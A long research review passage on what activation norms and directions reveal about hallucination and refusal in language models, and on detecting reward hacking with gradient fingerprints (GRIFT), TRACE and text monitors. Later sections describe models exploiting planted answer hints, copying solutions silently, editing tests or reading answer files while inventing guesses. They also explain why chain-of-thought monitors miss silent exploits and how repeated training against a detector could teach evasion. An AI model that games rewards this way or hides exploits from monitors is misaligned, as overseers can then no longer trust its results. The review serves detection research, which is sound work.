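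In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) compared activations for factual text and hallucinated text, which is fluent but false or unsupported. They tested three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on three datasets. Projecting each activation onto a single direction, the difference between the two class averages, gave one number with an average AUROC of 0.834, compared with 0.952 for a probe that used every coordinate. Differences in capacity at test time therefore don't explain why directions work, although finding the right direction still requires labelled data.

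When Lee and colleagues removed this direction from the activations, the AUROC fell to 0.499. This result does not rule out a signal in the norm, because a linear probe cannot separate classes with the same average activation, even if one class has much longer activations.

A fair test also needs a nonlinear classifier whose only input is the norm. A single threshold can identify toxic texts if their activations are longer than those of other texts, but not if some are unusually long and others unusually short. Aparin and Gaintseva used linear norm-only probes, which could have missed this second pattern.

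In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) studied how small models respond to questions they can't answer. They either refuse or confabulate, giving a confident wrong answer. In Qwen3-1.7B, the final-layer norm just before the answer differed between the two mainly in its spread. It averaged 1,636 for refusals and 1,627 for wrong answers, with standard deviations of 89 and 184. If both groups followed Gaussian distributions, a threshold on the norm would separate them with an AUROC of 0.52, and a threshold on the norm's distance from 1,636 would do so with an AUROC of 0.71.

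The questions themselves may explain some of this difference. All the refusals came from questions about events after the model's training cutoff, while the wrong answers came from a wider range of questions. Many of the questions used shared templates, and similar questions tend to produce similar activations whether or not the model refuses.

Researchers therefore need to match the texts in length, token position and wording, or measure how much these reveal by themselves. In the datasets used by Lee and colleagues, the number of words in the answer alone had an AUROC of 0.51 to 0.61. Kazei trained classifiers that saw only features of the question:

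- For refusals against wrong answers, the best of these classifiers was 82.0% accurate, compared with 89.4% for a probe on Qwen's activations.
- For correct answers against all others, the figures were 80.0% and 82.4%, so most of the probe's apparent success could come from the question. The question features here included a label for its expected difficulty.

The training settings can also favour one kind of probe. Many probes are trained with a penalty on the squared size of their weights. If every activation is divided by 100, the weights must be 100 times larger to give the same scores, which makes the penalty 10,000 times larger. A probe trained on raw activations could therefore beat one trained on unit-length activations without using the norm. Standardising each coordinate first, as *Grounding Probes* (2026) does, removes this difference in overall scale.

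### The norm in activation steering

Probes show what someone can read from an activation, but not how the model uses it. Activation steering tests how the model uses activations by changing them as it generates text. The usual method adds a multiple of a concept direction, such as the average activation for positive reviews minus the average for negative ones. This changes both the activation's direction and its norm.

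Suppose an activation has norm 10 and is perpendicular to the concept direction. Raising its cosine similarity with that direction to 0.7 requires adding a vector of length 9.8 along that direction, which increases the norm to 14. A cosine similarity of 0.3 requires a vector of length 3.1, which increases the norm only to 10.5. Strong steering by addition therefore lengthens the activation considerably, even if unintentionally.

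Aparin and Gaintseva separated the two effects with the formula

y = β‖h‖ (γs + √(1 − γ²) v)

Here s is the unit vector in the concept direction, and v is the unit vector along the part of h perpendicular to s. The new activation y always has cosine similarity γ with s, and β changes only the norm. The table compares an unchanged norm (β = 1) with one that is 20% larger (β = 1.2). Perplexity is measured on ordinary text and given as a multiple of its value without steering. The gain is the improvement, in percentage points, on the concept's own test, such as the share of generated reviews that are positive.

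| Cosine with concept | Perplexity, same norm | Perplexity, 20% larger norm | Gain, same norm | Gain, 20% larger norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.71 | 1.69 | 6.03 | 6.02 |
| 0.5 | 7.98 | 6.21 | 6.72 | 7.33 |
| 0.7 | 151.8 | 83.5 | 3.45 | 4.83 |

At the strongest setting, the larger norm reduced perplexity by a factor of about 1.8 and changed the gain by only 1.4 points. But perplexity was still 83.5 times its normal value, so the model remained badly damaged. At a cosine of 0.3, the gain was larger and the norm made almost no difference, so there was little reason to use the strength at which the norm mattered most.

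Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a longer activation leaves more room for information other than the concept. Another explanation is that each later layer's output changes the direction of the residual stream less when the stream is longer. This could help if the distorted activation makes later layers produce poor outputs.

In *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, Vardhan and Teja (2026) changed the direction and norm of activations separately, moving each activation the same distance in both cases. For example, to move an activation of norm 20 by a distance of 5, they would either change its norm to 15 or 25 or rotate it by 14.4° in a random direction. They made these changes at every token in eight middle layers of Pythia-410M.

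At a distance of 5, rotation raised the average loss per token by 3.76, compared with 0.70 for changing the norm. But the norm mattered more in a grammar test, where the model should prefer "the dogs run" to "the dogs runs". Accuracy fell from 89.5% to 87.9% after rotation and to 69.1% after the change in norm.

The norm therefore has some function in this model, though the grammar result may overstate it. Vardhan and Teja chose at random whether to lengthen or shorten activations. If the two sentences in a pair received opposite changes, that would distort the comparison between them. Models that use RMSNorm, as many recent ones do, also showed different patterns from Pythia, which uses an older kind of normalisation.

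Directions are not always reliable either. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) studied 36 datasets of assistant behaviour and personality with Llama 2 7B Chat. Steering was more reliable when the differences between the activations for matching and non-matching answers pointed in similar directions across examples. When they pointed in different directions, their average represented the behaviour poorly. A single direction may therefore represent a concept poorly even when the concept is not stored in the norm.

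### A hallucination study that favours the norm

The main evidence on the other side comes from Korun (2026), in *From Prerequisites to Predictions*, which tested whether different causes of hallucination leave different marks in activations. The model was GPT-2 small, an early language model with 124 million parameters. There were 15 prompts of each of three types:

- Prompts with little context, such as "It is".
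- Ambiguous prompts, such as "She picked up the bat and".
- Prompts that combine technical terms in ways the model had almost certainly never seen, such as "The xenoplasmic refractometry of late-Holocene".

The model wrote 60 tokens after each prompt, and Korun repeated the experiment 20 times with different random seeds. The final-layer activations had an average norm of 237.3 for the unfamiliar combinations, 245.8 for the prompts with little context and 243.6 for the ambiguous ones. The unfamiliar combinations had the lowest norm in 19 of the 20 runs.

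The median effect size was a rank-biserial correlation of −0.28. This measure equals twice the AUROC minus 1, so a low norm would identify the unfamiliar prompts with an AUROC of about 0.64. The difference from prompts with little context was statistically significant in only four runs, and the difference from ambiguous prompts in three.

Korun also computed two directional measures based on the cosine similarity between an activation and the centres of clusters of ordinary activations. They seemed to work well only when every token counted as a separate observation, with significant differences in up to 17 of the 20 runs. When Korun averaged each prompt's tokens first, no comparison was significant in more than three runs.

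The second analysis is the right one, because tokens from the same text resemble each other. If n tokens include m from each text, and two tokens from the same text have a correlation of ρ, they provide about as much information as n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent tokens. With 60 tokens per text and a correlation of 0.2, 900 tokens are equivalent to about 70 independent ones. Treating tokens as independent made significant results 4 to 16 times as common for the norm and the two directional measures.

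The norm was the strongest separating variable in these activations, but it did not separate them strongly. The 20 runs reused the same prompts, so 19 matching results show that the effect is stable for those prompts, not that it would hold for others. Korun estimates that detecting an effect of this size reliably would take at least 30 prompts per type. Noether's formula, a standard sample-size calculation for this kind of test, gives about 67 for an 80% chance of a significant result.

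The unfamiliar prompts contained rare or invented words, and Korun notes that the rarity of these words may explain the difference in norm. The study also did not check which generated texts contained false statements, so it compared types of prompt rather than hallucinations with correct answers.

The sign of the effect also depended on which vector Korun measured. In all 20 runs, the tokens generated after unfamiliar prompts had longer input embeddings, with an average norm of 3.22 compared with 3.11 for the other types. This is probably because the model generated rarer words, which tend to have longer embeddings. A detector that treated short vectors as a sign of unfamiliar prompts would therefore do worse than chance if it used the embeddings instead of the final-layer activations.

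Even the final-layer norm may partly measure direction. Kazei points out that the Hugging Face software library stores the final activation only after the last normalisation, and its version of GPT-2 does this too. Korun used the same library, and if the activations came from that stored output, their norms depended only on the direction of the activations before normalisation.

### Why the directional measures failed

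Korun's directional measures were much less flexible than a trained probe. They reduced each activation to its similarity with a few cluster centres, without using labels. Those similarities were nearly all above 0.98, because GPT-2's activations share a large common component.

Suppose every activation is the sum of a shared vector of length 10 and an individual part of length 1, perpendicular to the shared vector. If the individual parts of two activations are also perpendicular to each other, the activations have a cosine similarity of 0.99. Subtracting the shared vector from both lowers the similarity to 0. Korun suggests this kind of correction but does not test whether it would reveal a difference between the prompts. A probe trained on the full activations might also have found a difference.

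The failure of these measures is consistent with the success of the unit-length probes. Aparin and Gaintseva searched for the direction that best separated known examples of a concept, while Korun tested whether unfamiliar prompts were less similar to ordinary ones. The two studies also used different models and tokens.

### Normalised and raw activations in later detectors

Kazei's tests on refusals more closely resemble the three-probe comparison. A probe on Qwen's final activations separated refusals from confabulations with 88.9% accuracy before the last normalisation and 89.4% after it. As with truthfulness and toxicity, removing the activations' original scale did not reduce the probe's accuracy.

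But the two probes had learned quite different directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.49. Kazei then pushed activations along each direction by about 0.9 times their norm and checked whether the model began its answer with typical refusal words. Pushing along the direction learned after normalisation produced these words for 92% of the test questions, compared with 41% for the other direction. Two directions can thus be equally good for detection and still differ greatly in their effect on the model. Scale alone can't explain this difference, because the last normalisation also applies learned weights that change an activation's direction.

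*Prediction of Prediction (PoP)* (Badu, 2026) detects hallucinations from the change in an activation's direction from one layer to the next. For Llama 3 8B Instruct on TruthfulQA, the detector had an AUROC of 0.755 with normalised activations and 0.689 without. Shuffling the layers lowered the AUROC to 0.583, and replacing the features with random ones gave 0.501.

The gain from normalising does not show that norms were harmful noise, because cosine similarity already ignores the norm and removing it cannot have improved that measure. The normalisation also subtracts the average of each activation's entries and applies learned weights, and other parts of the detector use the full activations. Badu lists the growth of the residual stream's norm as a baseline but leaves it out of the main results table.

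Some detectors use the norm as one feature among many. *MultiHaluDet* (2026) records it at several layers, along with statistics such as the standard deviation of the entries and the share of entries close to zero. A classifier trained on these features can learn separately for each layer whether a large or a small norm is suspicious.

### Opposite concepts and added components

The results for truthfulness and for unfamiliar prompts may differ because they concern different kinds of property. *The Tell-Tale Norm* (2026) argues that activations become longer when a model is reasoning. Its proof assumes that reasoning adds a component roughly perpendicular to the rest of the activation. If the rest has length 100 and the added component has length 30, the total length rises to √(100² + 30²), or about 104.4.

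The norm can reveal such a component but not its sign, just as it cannot separate two populations with opposite means. If positive and negative reviews have opposite values along a sentiment direction, that would explain why the norm reveals so little about sentiment.

Toxicity seems less like a pair of opposites, since a harmless comment may just lack the toxic component. But even if only toxic comments have this component, a small one barely changes the norm. If toxicity adds a perpendicular component of length 10 to an activation of length 100, the norm rises only to 100.5. With norms varying by 8%, as in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the norm would separate toxic from harmless comments with an AUROC of about 0.52. The projection onto the toxicity direction would have an AUROC of 0.99 if activations vary along that direction with a standard deviation of 3.

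Lee and colleagues measured a small hallucination signal, whose direction accounted for less than 3% of the total variance in the activations. The norm is more likely to help detect a property that changes a large part of the activation or its overall scale.

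## Can the gradient of a single response reveal reward hacking?

In three experiments with small language models, the direction of a response's gradient separated many reward hacks from honest responses. The experiments used Wang and colleagues' clustering method, GRIFT (short for Gradient Fingerprint). GRIFT discards the gradient's norm, but they also published average norms for two of the experiments. Based on a rough estimate from those averages, the norm alone would have worked poorly and inconsistently.

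### How GRIFT scores a response

GRIFT takes prompts and responses from one checkpoint, which is a saved version of the model during training, and processes them in seven steps:

1. It selects five layers. For each layer, it computes the cosine similarity between a token's activation before and after the layer, then averages over all response tokens. It keeps the layers with the lowest averages, which change the activation's direction most.
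2. It attaches adapters to the attention weights in those layers. An adapter adds the product of two thin matrices to a fixed weight matrix. For a weight matrix with 2,048 rows and columns, or about 4.2 million entries, GRIFT's adapter has about 131,000.
3. It computes the gradient of the response's loss, given the prompt, with respect to the adapter entries only.
4. It multiplies this gradient by a fixed random matrix, which reduces it to 1,024 numbers.
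5. It divides the result by its L2 norm. The resulting vector of length one is the fingerprint.
6. K-means, a standard clustering algorithm, groups the fingerprints into two clusters so that the total squared distance to the cluster centres is as small as possible.
7. GPT-5.3, standing in for a human expert, reads the 16 responses nearest each centre and judges whether each is a hack. The cluster with the larger share of non-hacks becomes the honest one.

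The random matrix in step 4 roughly preserves angles. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (2026), which traces behaviours to individual training responses, gives the resulting error in cosine similarity as about 1/√d for a vector of d numbers. This is about 0.09 for 128 numbers and 0.03 for GRIFT's 1,024.

If f is the fingerprint and μ₁ and μ₀ are the centres of the hacking and honest clusters, the score is

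score = exp(−‖f − μ₁‖²) / (exp(−‖f − μ₁‖²) + exp(−‖f − μ₀‖²))

Because f has length one, doubling a response's gradient doesn't change its score, and ‖f − μ‖² equals 1 + ‖μ‖² − 2 f · μ. The score therefore depends on the response only through f · (μ₁ − μ₀). In effect, GRIFT is a linear classifier on the gradient's direction, with weights that come from clustering instead of labelled examples.

On a test of logical reasoning, using adapters in only the five selected layers instead of every layer raised GRIFT's F1 (a measure of accuracy explained below) from 0.69–0.79 to 0.77–0.83. It also cut the average running time from 10.2 to 2.8 minutes.

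### The three loopholes

The maths and code experiments follow *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (Wang, Joshi and colleagues, 2025), which used training environments with deliberate loopholes. In the maths environment, each prompt contained the correct answer disguised as a problem number. In the code environment, the prompt gave a solution openly but told the model not to cheat, and to say so if it used the solution.

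To label the responses, the researchers replaced the correct hint with a wrong one. They classed a response as honest if the model was right both times, and as a hack if it was right only with the correct hint.

The logic experiment used AR-LSAT, a set of multiple-choice questions from a law school admission test. The prompts contained no hints, but a model could still earn the reward by guessing. GPT-5 checked the reasoning behind each correct answer, and if it was flawed, the answer counted as a hack. This definition is broad because it includes accidental reasoning errors that happen to lead to the right option.

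### Comparison with TRACE and a text monitor

Wang and colleagues compared GRIFT with two other detectors. One was a chain-of-thought monitor, a language model that reads the written reasoning and judges whether it shows signs of cheating. They used Qwen2.5-72B as the monitor for maths and logic and Qwen2.5-32B for code.

The other was TRACE, which Wang, Joshi and colleagues had introduced with their environments. TRACE relies on the assumption that a loophole takes less effort than the real task. It cuts the reasoning off at several points, makes the model answer immediately and records the average reward at each point. The score is the area under the curve of reward against the share of reasoning kept. With cuts at 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%, a model that copies a planted answer may get a reward of 1 every time, while a model that needs its reasoning may get 0, 0, 0, 0.5 and 1, for an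 average of 0.3. TRACE flags responses that score above the model's average score before reinforcement learning.

The researchers measured detection by F1, which combines precision P and recall R:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A detector with a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.6 has an F1 of 0.72. The table shows approximate results.

| Experiment | GRIFT | TRACE | Text monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, early in training | 0.67 to 0.77 | at most 0.53 | at most 0.43 |
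| Code | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Logic | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

GRIFT did best in all three, but the comparison favoured it in some ways. It used GPT-5.3's judgements of 32 responses, and GPT-5.3 is a much stronger model than the monitors. The logic questions were also a poor fit for TRACE. Its developers had warned that models rely less on written reasoning when they can pick from a list of answers, so an early answer is weaker evidence of cheating.

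Wang, Joshi and colleagues tested TRACE on maths only after the hacking model was earning more reward than an honestly trained one. At that stage, TRACE reached an F1 of nearly 1.0, compared with about 0.7 for a text monitor. GRIFT therefore has an advantage in maths mainly before hacking becomes widespread, when an intervention would be most useful.

Text monitors did badly because a planted answer is easy to use without mentioning it. In one TRACE test, a calculation such as 3×3+3 replaced a direct hint such as 12. The model took longer to learn to exploit the hint, and a large monitor caught the exploit more often because the model had to write out the calculation.

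GPT-5.3's labels for the clusters have the same weakness, because they also come from reading the text. In the code experiment, GPT-5.3 correctly identified the honest cluster but greatly overestimated how much of it was honest. It rated 94% to 100% of the sampled responses in that cluster as honest. By the wrong-hint test, only 55% to 59% of the cluster was honest, compared with 9% to 10% of the hacking cluster.

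### Training on the responses that GRIFT keeps

Wang and colleagues also used GRIFT to clean training data. They stopped reinforcement learning before hacking dominated, sampled new responses and kept those with correct final answers. They then used GRIFT, TRACE or random selection to choose which of these responses to train on. The table shows accuracy in percent. For maths and code, an answer counts as correct only if it passes the wrong-hint test.

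| Training | Maths | Code | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint before the new training | 30.5 | 19.6 | 45.6 |
| Reinforcement learning continues | 5.7 | 16.2 | 44.3 |
| Random selection | 32.0 | 15.9 | 48.3 |
| TRACE selection | 35.0 | 15.4 | 50.4 |
| GRIFT selection | 37.1 | 23.3 | 53.5 |
| No loophole from the start | 48.4 | 36.5 | not applicable |

The maths test had 440 problems, so the model trained with GRIFT solved 22 more than the one trained on a random selection and nine more than the one trained with TRACE. Each percentage has a standard error of about 2.3 points, which makes the lead over TRACE too small to rule out chance. The evidence is stronger across all three experiments, since GRIFT came first in each. In maths, 88% of the responses GRIFT selected passed the wrong-hint test, compared with 71% for TRACE.

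Filtering reduced the maths model's reliance on hints but did not end it. With the correct hint in the prompt, the model scored 45.7%, which is 8.6 points above its true accuracy. After random selection, the gap was 13.8 points.

This was a single round of filtering. Repeated training against GRIFT might teach a model to hack in ways that GRIFT misses. Wang, Joshi and colleagues expect that penalising high TRACE scores throughout training would have this effect for TRACE.

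### Did the hacks have larger gradients?

In an appendix on surface features such as response length, Wang and colleagues also list the average gradient norm for hacks and honest responses, with its standard deviation. They did not convert these figures into detection rates, but an estimate is possible. If norms in the two groups follow normal distributions with means m₁ and m₀ and standard deviations s₁ and s₀, then

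AUROC = Φ((m₁ − m₀) / √(s₁² + s₀²))

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. For maths at step 10, the difference in means is 0.05 and the square root is 0.127. Their ratio is 0.39, which gives an AUROC of 0.65.

The last two columns of the table are such estimates, not results from the paper. The first of these columns assumes normal distributions, and the second assumes log-normal ones, which cannot be negative and allow a few very large values. The number of responses is in brackets.

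| Experiment | Norm of hacks | Norm of honest responses | AUROC, normal | AUROC, log-normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, step 5 | 0.23 ± 0.11 (109) | 0.24 ± 0.12 (261) | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Maths, step 10 | 0.27 ± 0.09 (69) | 0.22 ± 0.09 (325) | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Logic, step 5 | 0.33 ± 0.45 (226) | 0.25 ± 0.13 (32) | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| Logic, step 10 | 0.36 ± 0.42 (201) | 0.31 ± 0.12 (47) | 0.55 | 0.42 |

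In maths, hacks had slightly smaller norms than honest responses at step 5 and larger ones at step 10. The step 5 estimate has a standard error of about 0.03, so it is compatible with no difference. The step 10 estimate is about four standard errors above the chance level of 0.5, so the norm probably contained a weak signal by then.

That signal would detect reward hacking poorly. A threshold of 0.27 would catch half of the hacks at step 10 but also flag 29% of the honest responses. In this sample, that means about 35 correct flags and 94 false ones.

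Response length does not explain the step-10 difference. Hacks averaged 282 words and honest responses 292, which would change the norm by about 2% under the square-root rule, but the observed difference is 23%. The model's confidence in its tokens may explain more of it, since less probable tokens have larger gradients. If so, the difference should shrink or reverse as training makes the hacks more probable, but the published norms stop at step 10.

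The logic results are harder to interpret because a few hacks must have had very large gradients. A normal distribution with mean 0.33 and standard deviation 0.45 would put 23% of the norms below zero, which is impossible. The log-normal estimate is more realistic, and under it the typical hack has a smaller norm than the typical honest response, although the average for hacks is larger. The two groups overlap heavily under either distribution.

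A very high threshold might still catch a few of the extreme hacks with few false alarms. The means and standard deviations alone cannot confirm this, and the sample of honest responses is small.

### What GRIFT leaves untested

GRIFT's results and these norms suggest that direction was more useful, but the paper doesn't report the direct test of running the same pipeline without scaling the gradients to length one. There is good reason to expect scaling to help. Suppose 50 gradients of length 0.3 point along one axis, 50 of the same length point along a perpendicular axis, and one of length 5 points along the first axis. Splitting them into two clusters by direction gives a total squared distance of 21.7, because the long gradient is far from its cluster's centre. Giving the long gradient its own cluster lowers the total to 4.5, so K-means would do that and put the two directions in the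 same cluster. After scaling, the long gradient coincides with the others on its axis, and grouping by direction gives a total of zero.

*Which Rollout Taught It That?* includes a kind of control that GRIFT lacks. The control ranks responses by the norm of their gradients, without comparing the gradients with the behaviour in question. If this ranking does about as well as the cosine method, the cosine method's apparent success comes from gradient size.

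The same work describes how easily a directional method can miss the relevant part of the gradient. An earlier version of its code kept only the first 65,536 entries of each gradient, which covered about 43 rows of the token embedding table. None of those rows belonged to the tokens that triggered the behaviour.

*Grad Detect* (Kamat, Blake and Werness, 2026) also discards the norm. Its detector predicts whether a model will answer a question correctly. Like GradSafe, it pairs the question with a fixed reply, "Sure" or "Unfortunately". It then compares the gradient in each layer with average gradients from questions the model answered correctly, answered wrongly or declined to answer. It distinguished correct from incorrect answers with an AUROC of 0.78 to 0.86 across eleven models and four sets of questions.

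Kamat and colleagues chose cosine similarity because a gradient's norm varies with sequence length and vocabulary. This reason is weaker for their method than for GRIFT, because their method uses the same reply for every question and the reply's length therefore cannot make the norm vary.

The clusters in GRIFT's maths experiment may partly reflect problem difficulty rather than reward hacking. A response counts as honest only if the model can solve the problem despite a wrong hint, so honest responses come mostly from easier problems.

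Wang and colleagues tested whether other information would work as well as gradients. The table shows F1 on maths for GRIFT and three alternatives. The first clusters text embeddings, which represent the meaning of a text, and the second clusters activations from GRIFT's five layers. The third is a linear classifier trained on the same activations with labelled examples.

| Method | Step 5 | Step 10 | Step 15 | Step 20 |
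|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRIFT | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.16 |
| Text embeddings, clustered | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| Activations, clustered | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.20 |
| Activations, classifier | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.52 |

The topic and wording of the responses do not seem to explain GRIFT's success, because text embeddings did much worse at the first three checkpoints. Problem difficulty could still explain it, since an embedding may not capture difficulty.

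The classifier's score of 0.49 shows that access to directional information does not guarantee detection, but not that the activations lacked the information. A linear classifier separates responses with a flat boundary, as K-means does with two clusters, so it could have matched the 0.65 from clustering. The classifier probably learned a poor boundary, perhaps because it had thousands of weights and few labelled responses.

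The LessWrong post *linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking* reports that linear probes detected hacking almost perfectly on a smaller model with a simpler loophole. The hacked responses only copied a value from the prompt, so anyone could spot the hack by reading them.

GRIFT failed at step 20, when 92% of the maths responses were hacks. Wang and colleagues attribute this to K-means, which tends to form clusters of similar size and so split the hacks between them. In the logic experiment, a third cluster had appeared by step 25, and F1 fell because GRIFT allows for only two.

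F1 may exaggerate the failure. When 92% of responses are hacks, labeling every response a hack gives an F1 of 0.96 if hacks are the positive class, while labeling every response honest gives 0.15 if honest responses are the positive class. The paper doesn't specify the positive class, but GRIFT's 0.16 is close to the second figure. By the wrong-hint test, 47% of the responses in one cluster were honest at step 20, compared with 4.5% in the other. The gradients' directions therefore still contained some information about which responses were hacks, but splitting the responses into two clusters used it badly.

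### Small gradients and correct answers

Wen and colleagues found that, among eight responses to the same maths problem, those with smaller length-corrected gradient norms were more often correct. This is the strongest evidence for using the norm of a single response's gradient as a signal.

This signal is a weak detector. The published accuracies imply that a response's rank among the eight, used as its score, separates correct from incorrect responses with an AUROC of about 0.57 at step 10 and 0.54 at step 20. These estimates somewhat understate how well rank separates responses to the same problem, because they include problems where all eight responses were right or all were wrong, so there were no correct and incorrect responses to compare.

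The same signal worked well as a reward. It raised the average maths accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model from 42.6% to 69.8%, compared with 66.5% for a reward based on the model's confidence and 67.1% for one that checked the final answers. A weak signal can be enough for training because training adds up small effects over thousands of comparisons, while a detector has to judge each response separately.

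Wen and colleagues also tested where the benefit came from. Applying the same ranking to the confidence reward raised its result to 68.0%, so the ranking accounted for part of the advantage. The output layer's gradient alone gave 69.5%, almost as much as the full gradient. The output layer's gradient depends only on the prediction errors and the activations, so most of the useful information was available without a full backward pass.

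The norm reward also remained more reliable late in training. The responses that the confidence reward ranked highest became less often correct, while those with the smallest gradients did not. But when the researchers trained a smaller model on programming problems, the confidence reward led to higher average accuracy (25.4% compared with 23.6%). They suggest that correct code often depends on discrete choices of algorithm, which the norm may not reflect.

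Size can be more informative than direction for predicting correctness. *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning* (2026) found that the distance activations moved between tokens and layers predicted correct answers in reasoning models much better than cosine similarity did.

However, a response can be correct without being honest. One that copies a planted answer matches the reference answer, so these tests would count it as correct. A detector that treats small gradients as a sign of honesty could therefore miss a hack that the model is confident in.

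### How well text-based detectors work now

Gradient methods need access to the model's weights and a backward pass for every response, so they are worth using only where reading the response is not enough. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) combined eleven public datasets on reward hacking and tested six language models as detectors, without extra training. The tests used 5,021 responses from six of the datasets, and each detector took the transcript and output a probability of hacking. The table shows the five models that completed every test.

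| Detector | AUROC, all sources | Honest responses flagged | AUROC, long tool use | AUROC, other sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 0.962 | 3.5% | 0.878 | 0.978 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.960 | 2.2% | 0.902 | 0.978 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.936 | 6.4% | 0.847 | 0.958 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.890 | 6.2% | 0.791 | 0.913 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.817 | 35.3% | 0.871 | 0.805 |

The best detectors do much better than the text monitors in the GRIFT experiments, but they were tested on different hacks. Many of the hacks in RH-Detect leave evidence in the transcript, such as an edited test or a program with hard-coded answers. In one example, an agent playing a word game reads the answer from a file and then invents plausible guesses. The guesses are deceptive, but the transcript shows the agent opening the file. A model that silently uses a planted answer leaves no such record, so these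 results do not show that a text detector would catch it.

Four of the five detectors were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate on long transcripts of models using tools. Quan and colleagues caution that these transcripts also differ from the others in task, format and labelling, so length may not be the cause.

Removing the written reasoning raised the AUROC of a small Qwen model from 0.779 to 0.849 but lowered that of Qwen 3.5 Flash from 0.977 to 0.950 on a smaller sample. When Qwen 3.5 Flash was given only the reasoning, its AUROC was 0.645. Most of the evidence was therefore in the models' actions and answers, which a monitor that reads only the chain of thought would miss.

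Training a text detector does not reliably help it detect new kinds of hack. Quan and colleagues fine-tuned the small Qwen model on five of the six datasets and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each dataset. The average AUROC rose from 0.859 to 0.895, but on one dataset it fell from 0.869 to 0.729.

Text detectors can also be very cheap. Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026), in *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, trained a small text encoder that represents each transcript as a vector of length one, so the linear probe on top of it uses only direction. The probe's AUROC was 0.947, compared with 0.951 for a language model judge, at roughly a ten-thousandth of the cost per transcript. At a 5% false positive rate, the probe caught 83% of the hacks and the judge caught 71%. However, the encoder was trained on transcripts from the same collection as the test transcripts, an advantage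 the judge did not have.

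## Can the size or direction of training updates reveal reward hacking during a run?

In small language models, the gradient norm rose as reward hacking began, and the main direction of the weight changes turned further in a hacking run than in a clean one. These findings come without false-alarm rates, so neither measure is a tested detector yet. Both have been more useful for limiting hacking during training than for identifying it.

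### The gradient of a batch

GRIFT, the detector from Wang and colleagues, uses the gradient of one response, scaled to length one. Training instead combines the gradients of a whole batch of responses into the vector that changes the weights. Without clipping and other refinements, this vector is

g = (1/N) Σ_i A_i s_i

Here N is the number of responses, A_i is the advantage of response i, and s_i is the gradient of its log-probability. The norm of g depends on the size of the advantages and on how much the responses' gradients reinforce or cancel each other. The norm describes the run at one step and cannot show which responses were hacks.

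Suppose a hack earns a reward of 1, every other response earns 0, and the advantage is the reward minus the batch average. Suppose all hacks have the same unit vector s, and all other responses share a different unit vector s, perpendicular to the first. If a share q of the responses are hacks, the norm of g is √2 × q(1 − q). This is 0.07 when 5% are hacks, 0.35 when half are, and 0.07 when 95% are. The norm peaks while the hack is spreading, and a low norm could mean that the hack is either rare or nearly universal.

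A high norm can also come from useful learning. *EP-GRPO* (2026) modifies GRPO to keep learning when all responses to a prompt earn the same reward, a case where ordinary GRPO's gradient norm is near zero. The modified version had larger norms, with occasional sharp spikes, and earned higher rewards. But *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, lists spikes in the gradient norm among the signs that a run is about to fail. For reward hacking, it points instead to a sudden rise in KL divergence, which measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those of a reference model.

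### Why a sharp peak may mean an unreliable reward

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) make the strongest case for the norm in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They study proxy rewards, which stand in for what developers want, such as the scores from a reward model, a network trained to predict which of two responses people prefer. They argue that reward hacking often means training has reached a sharp peak of the proxy reward, where a small change to a response changes its score a lot.

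They measure a reward model's accuracy by its Bradley-Terry loss. The reward model gives response a a probability of σ(R(a) − R(b)) of being preferred to response b, where R is the reward and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x). The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual preferences, so a lower loss means a more accurate reward model. The argument has three steps:

1. Penalising the gradient norm steers training towards flat maxima, where small changes to the weights barely lower the reward.
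2. At a flat maximum, small changes to a response also have little effect on the proxy reward. The model therefore rarely writes two similar responses with very different scores.
3. The true reward is assumed to differ little between similar responses. A large difference in their proxy scores must then be an error, so fewer such pairs means less error of this kind.

The third step has an explicit bound. Let P be the share of response pairs that are similar but differ by more than K in proxy reward, and let D be the largest possible difference in their true rewards. If K is larger than D, the proxy's loss exceeds the true reward's loss by at least

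2 × (σ(K) − σ(D))² × P

If K is 3, D is 0.2 and 10% of pairs are of this kind, the excess loss is at least 0.03. For comparison, a reward model that always gives a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69.

The proof assumes that responses vary continuously, with Gaussian noise, while language models choose discrete tokens. It also requires a measure of distance under which similar responses deserve similar rewards, but in mathematics, changing one digit can make a correct answer wrong. The bound covers only errors from sharp peaks, so the reward can still be inaccurate in a flat region.

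The gradient norm is also an indirect measure of sharpness, because it measures slope. The slope is zero at the top of a peak, whether sharp or flat. But training noise keeps the weights slightly off the top, where the slope is roughly the curvature times the distance. At a distance of 0.1, a curvature of 1 gives a slope of 0.1 and a curvature of 100 gives a slope of 10. Far from any peak, a large norm may mean only that the model still has much to learn.

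### What the norm tracked in training

Ackermann and colleagues first trained Pythia 1B to summarise Reddit posts. They used a larger reward model as the true reward, so they could measure the smaller reward model's Bradley-Terry loss throughout training. They measured sharpness by making 32 random changes to the weights and recording the largest drop in reward.

The run used a KL penalty, which discourages the model from moving away from a reference model, and periodically replaced the reference with the current model. After each of these resets, the gradient norm spiked while the reward rose quickly. Once the reward levelled off, the norm, the sharpness and the Bradley-Terry loss all fell. Because all three followed the same reset cycle in one run, shared timing could explain part of the correlation.

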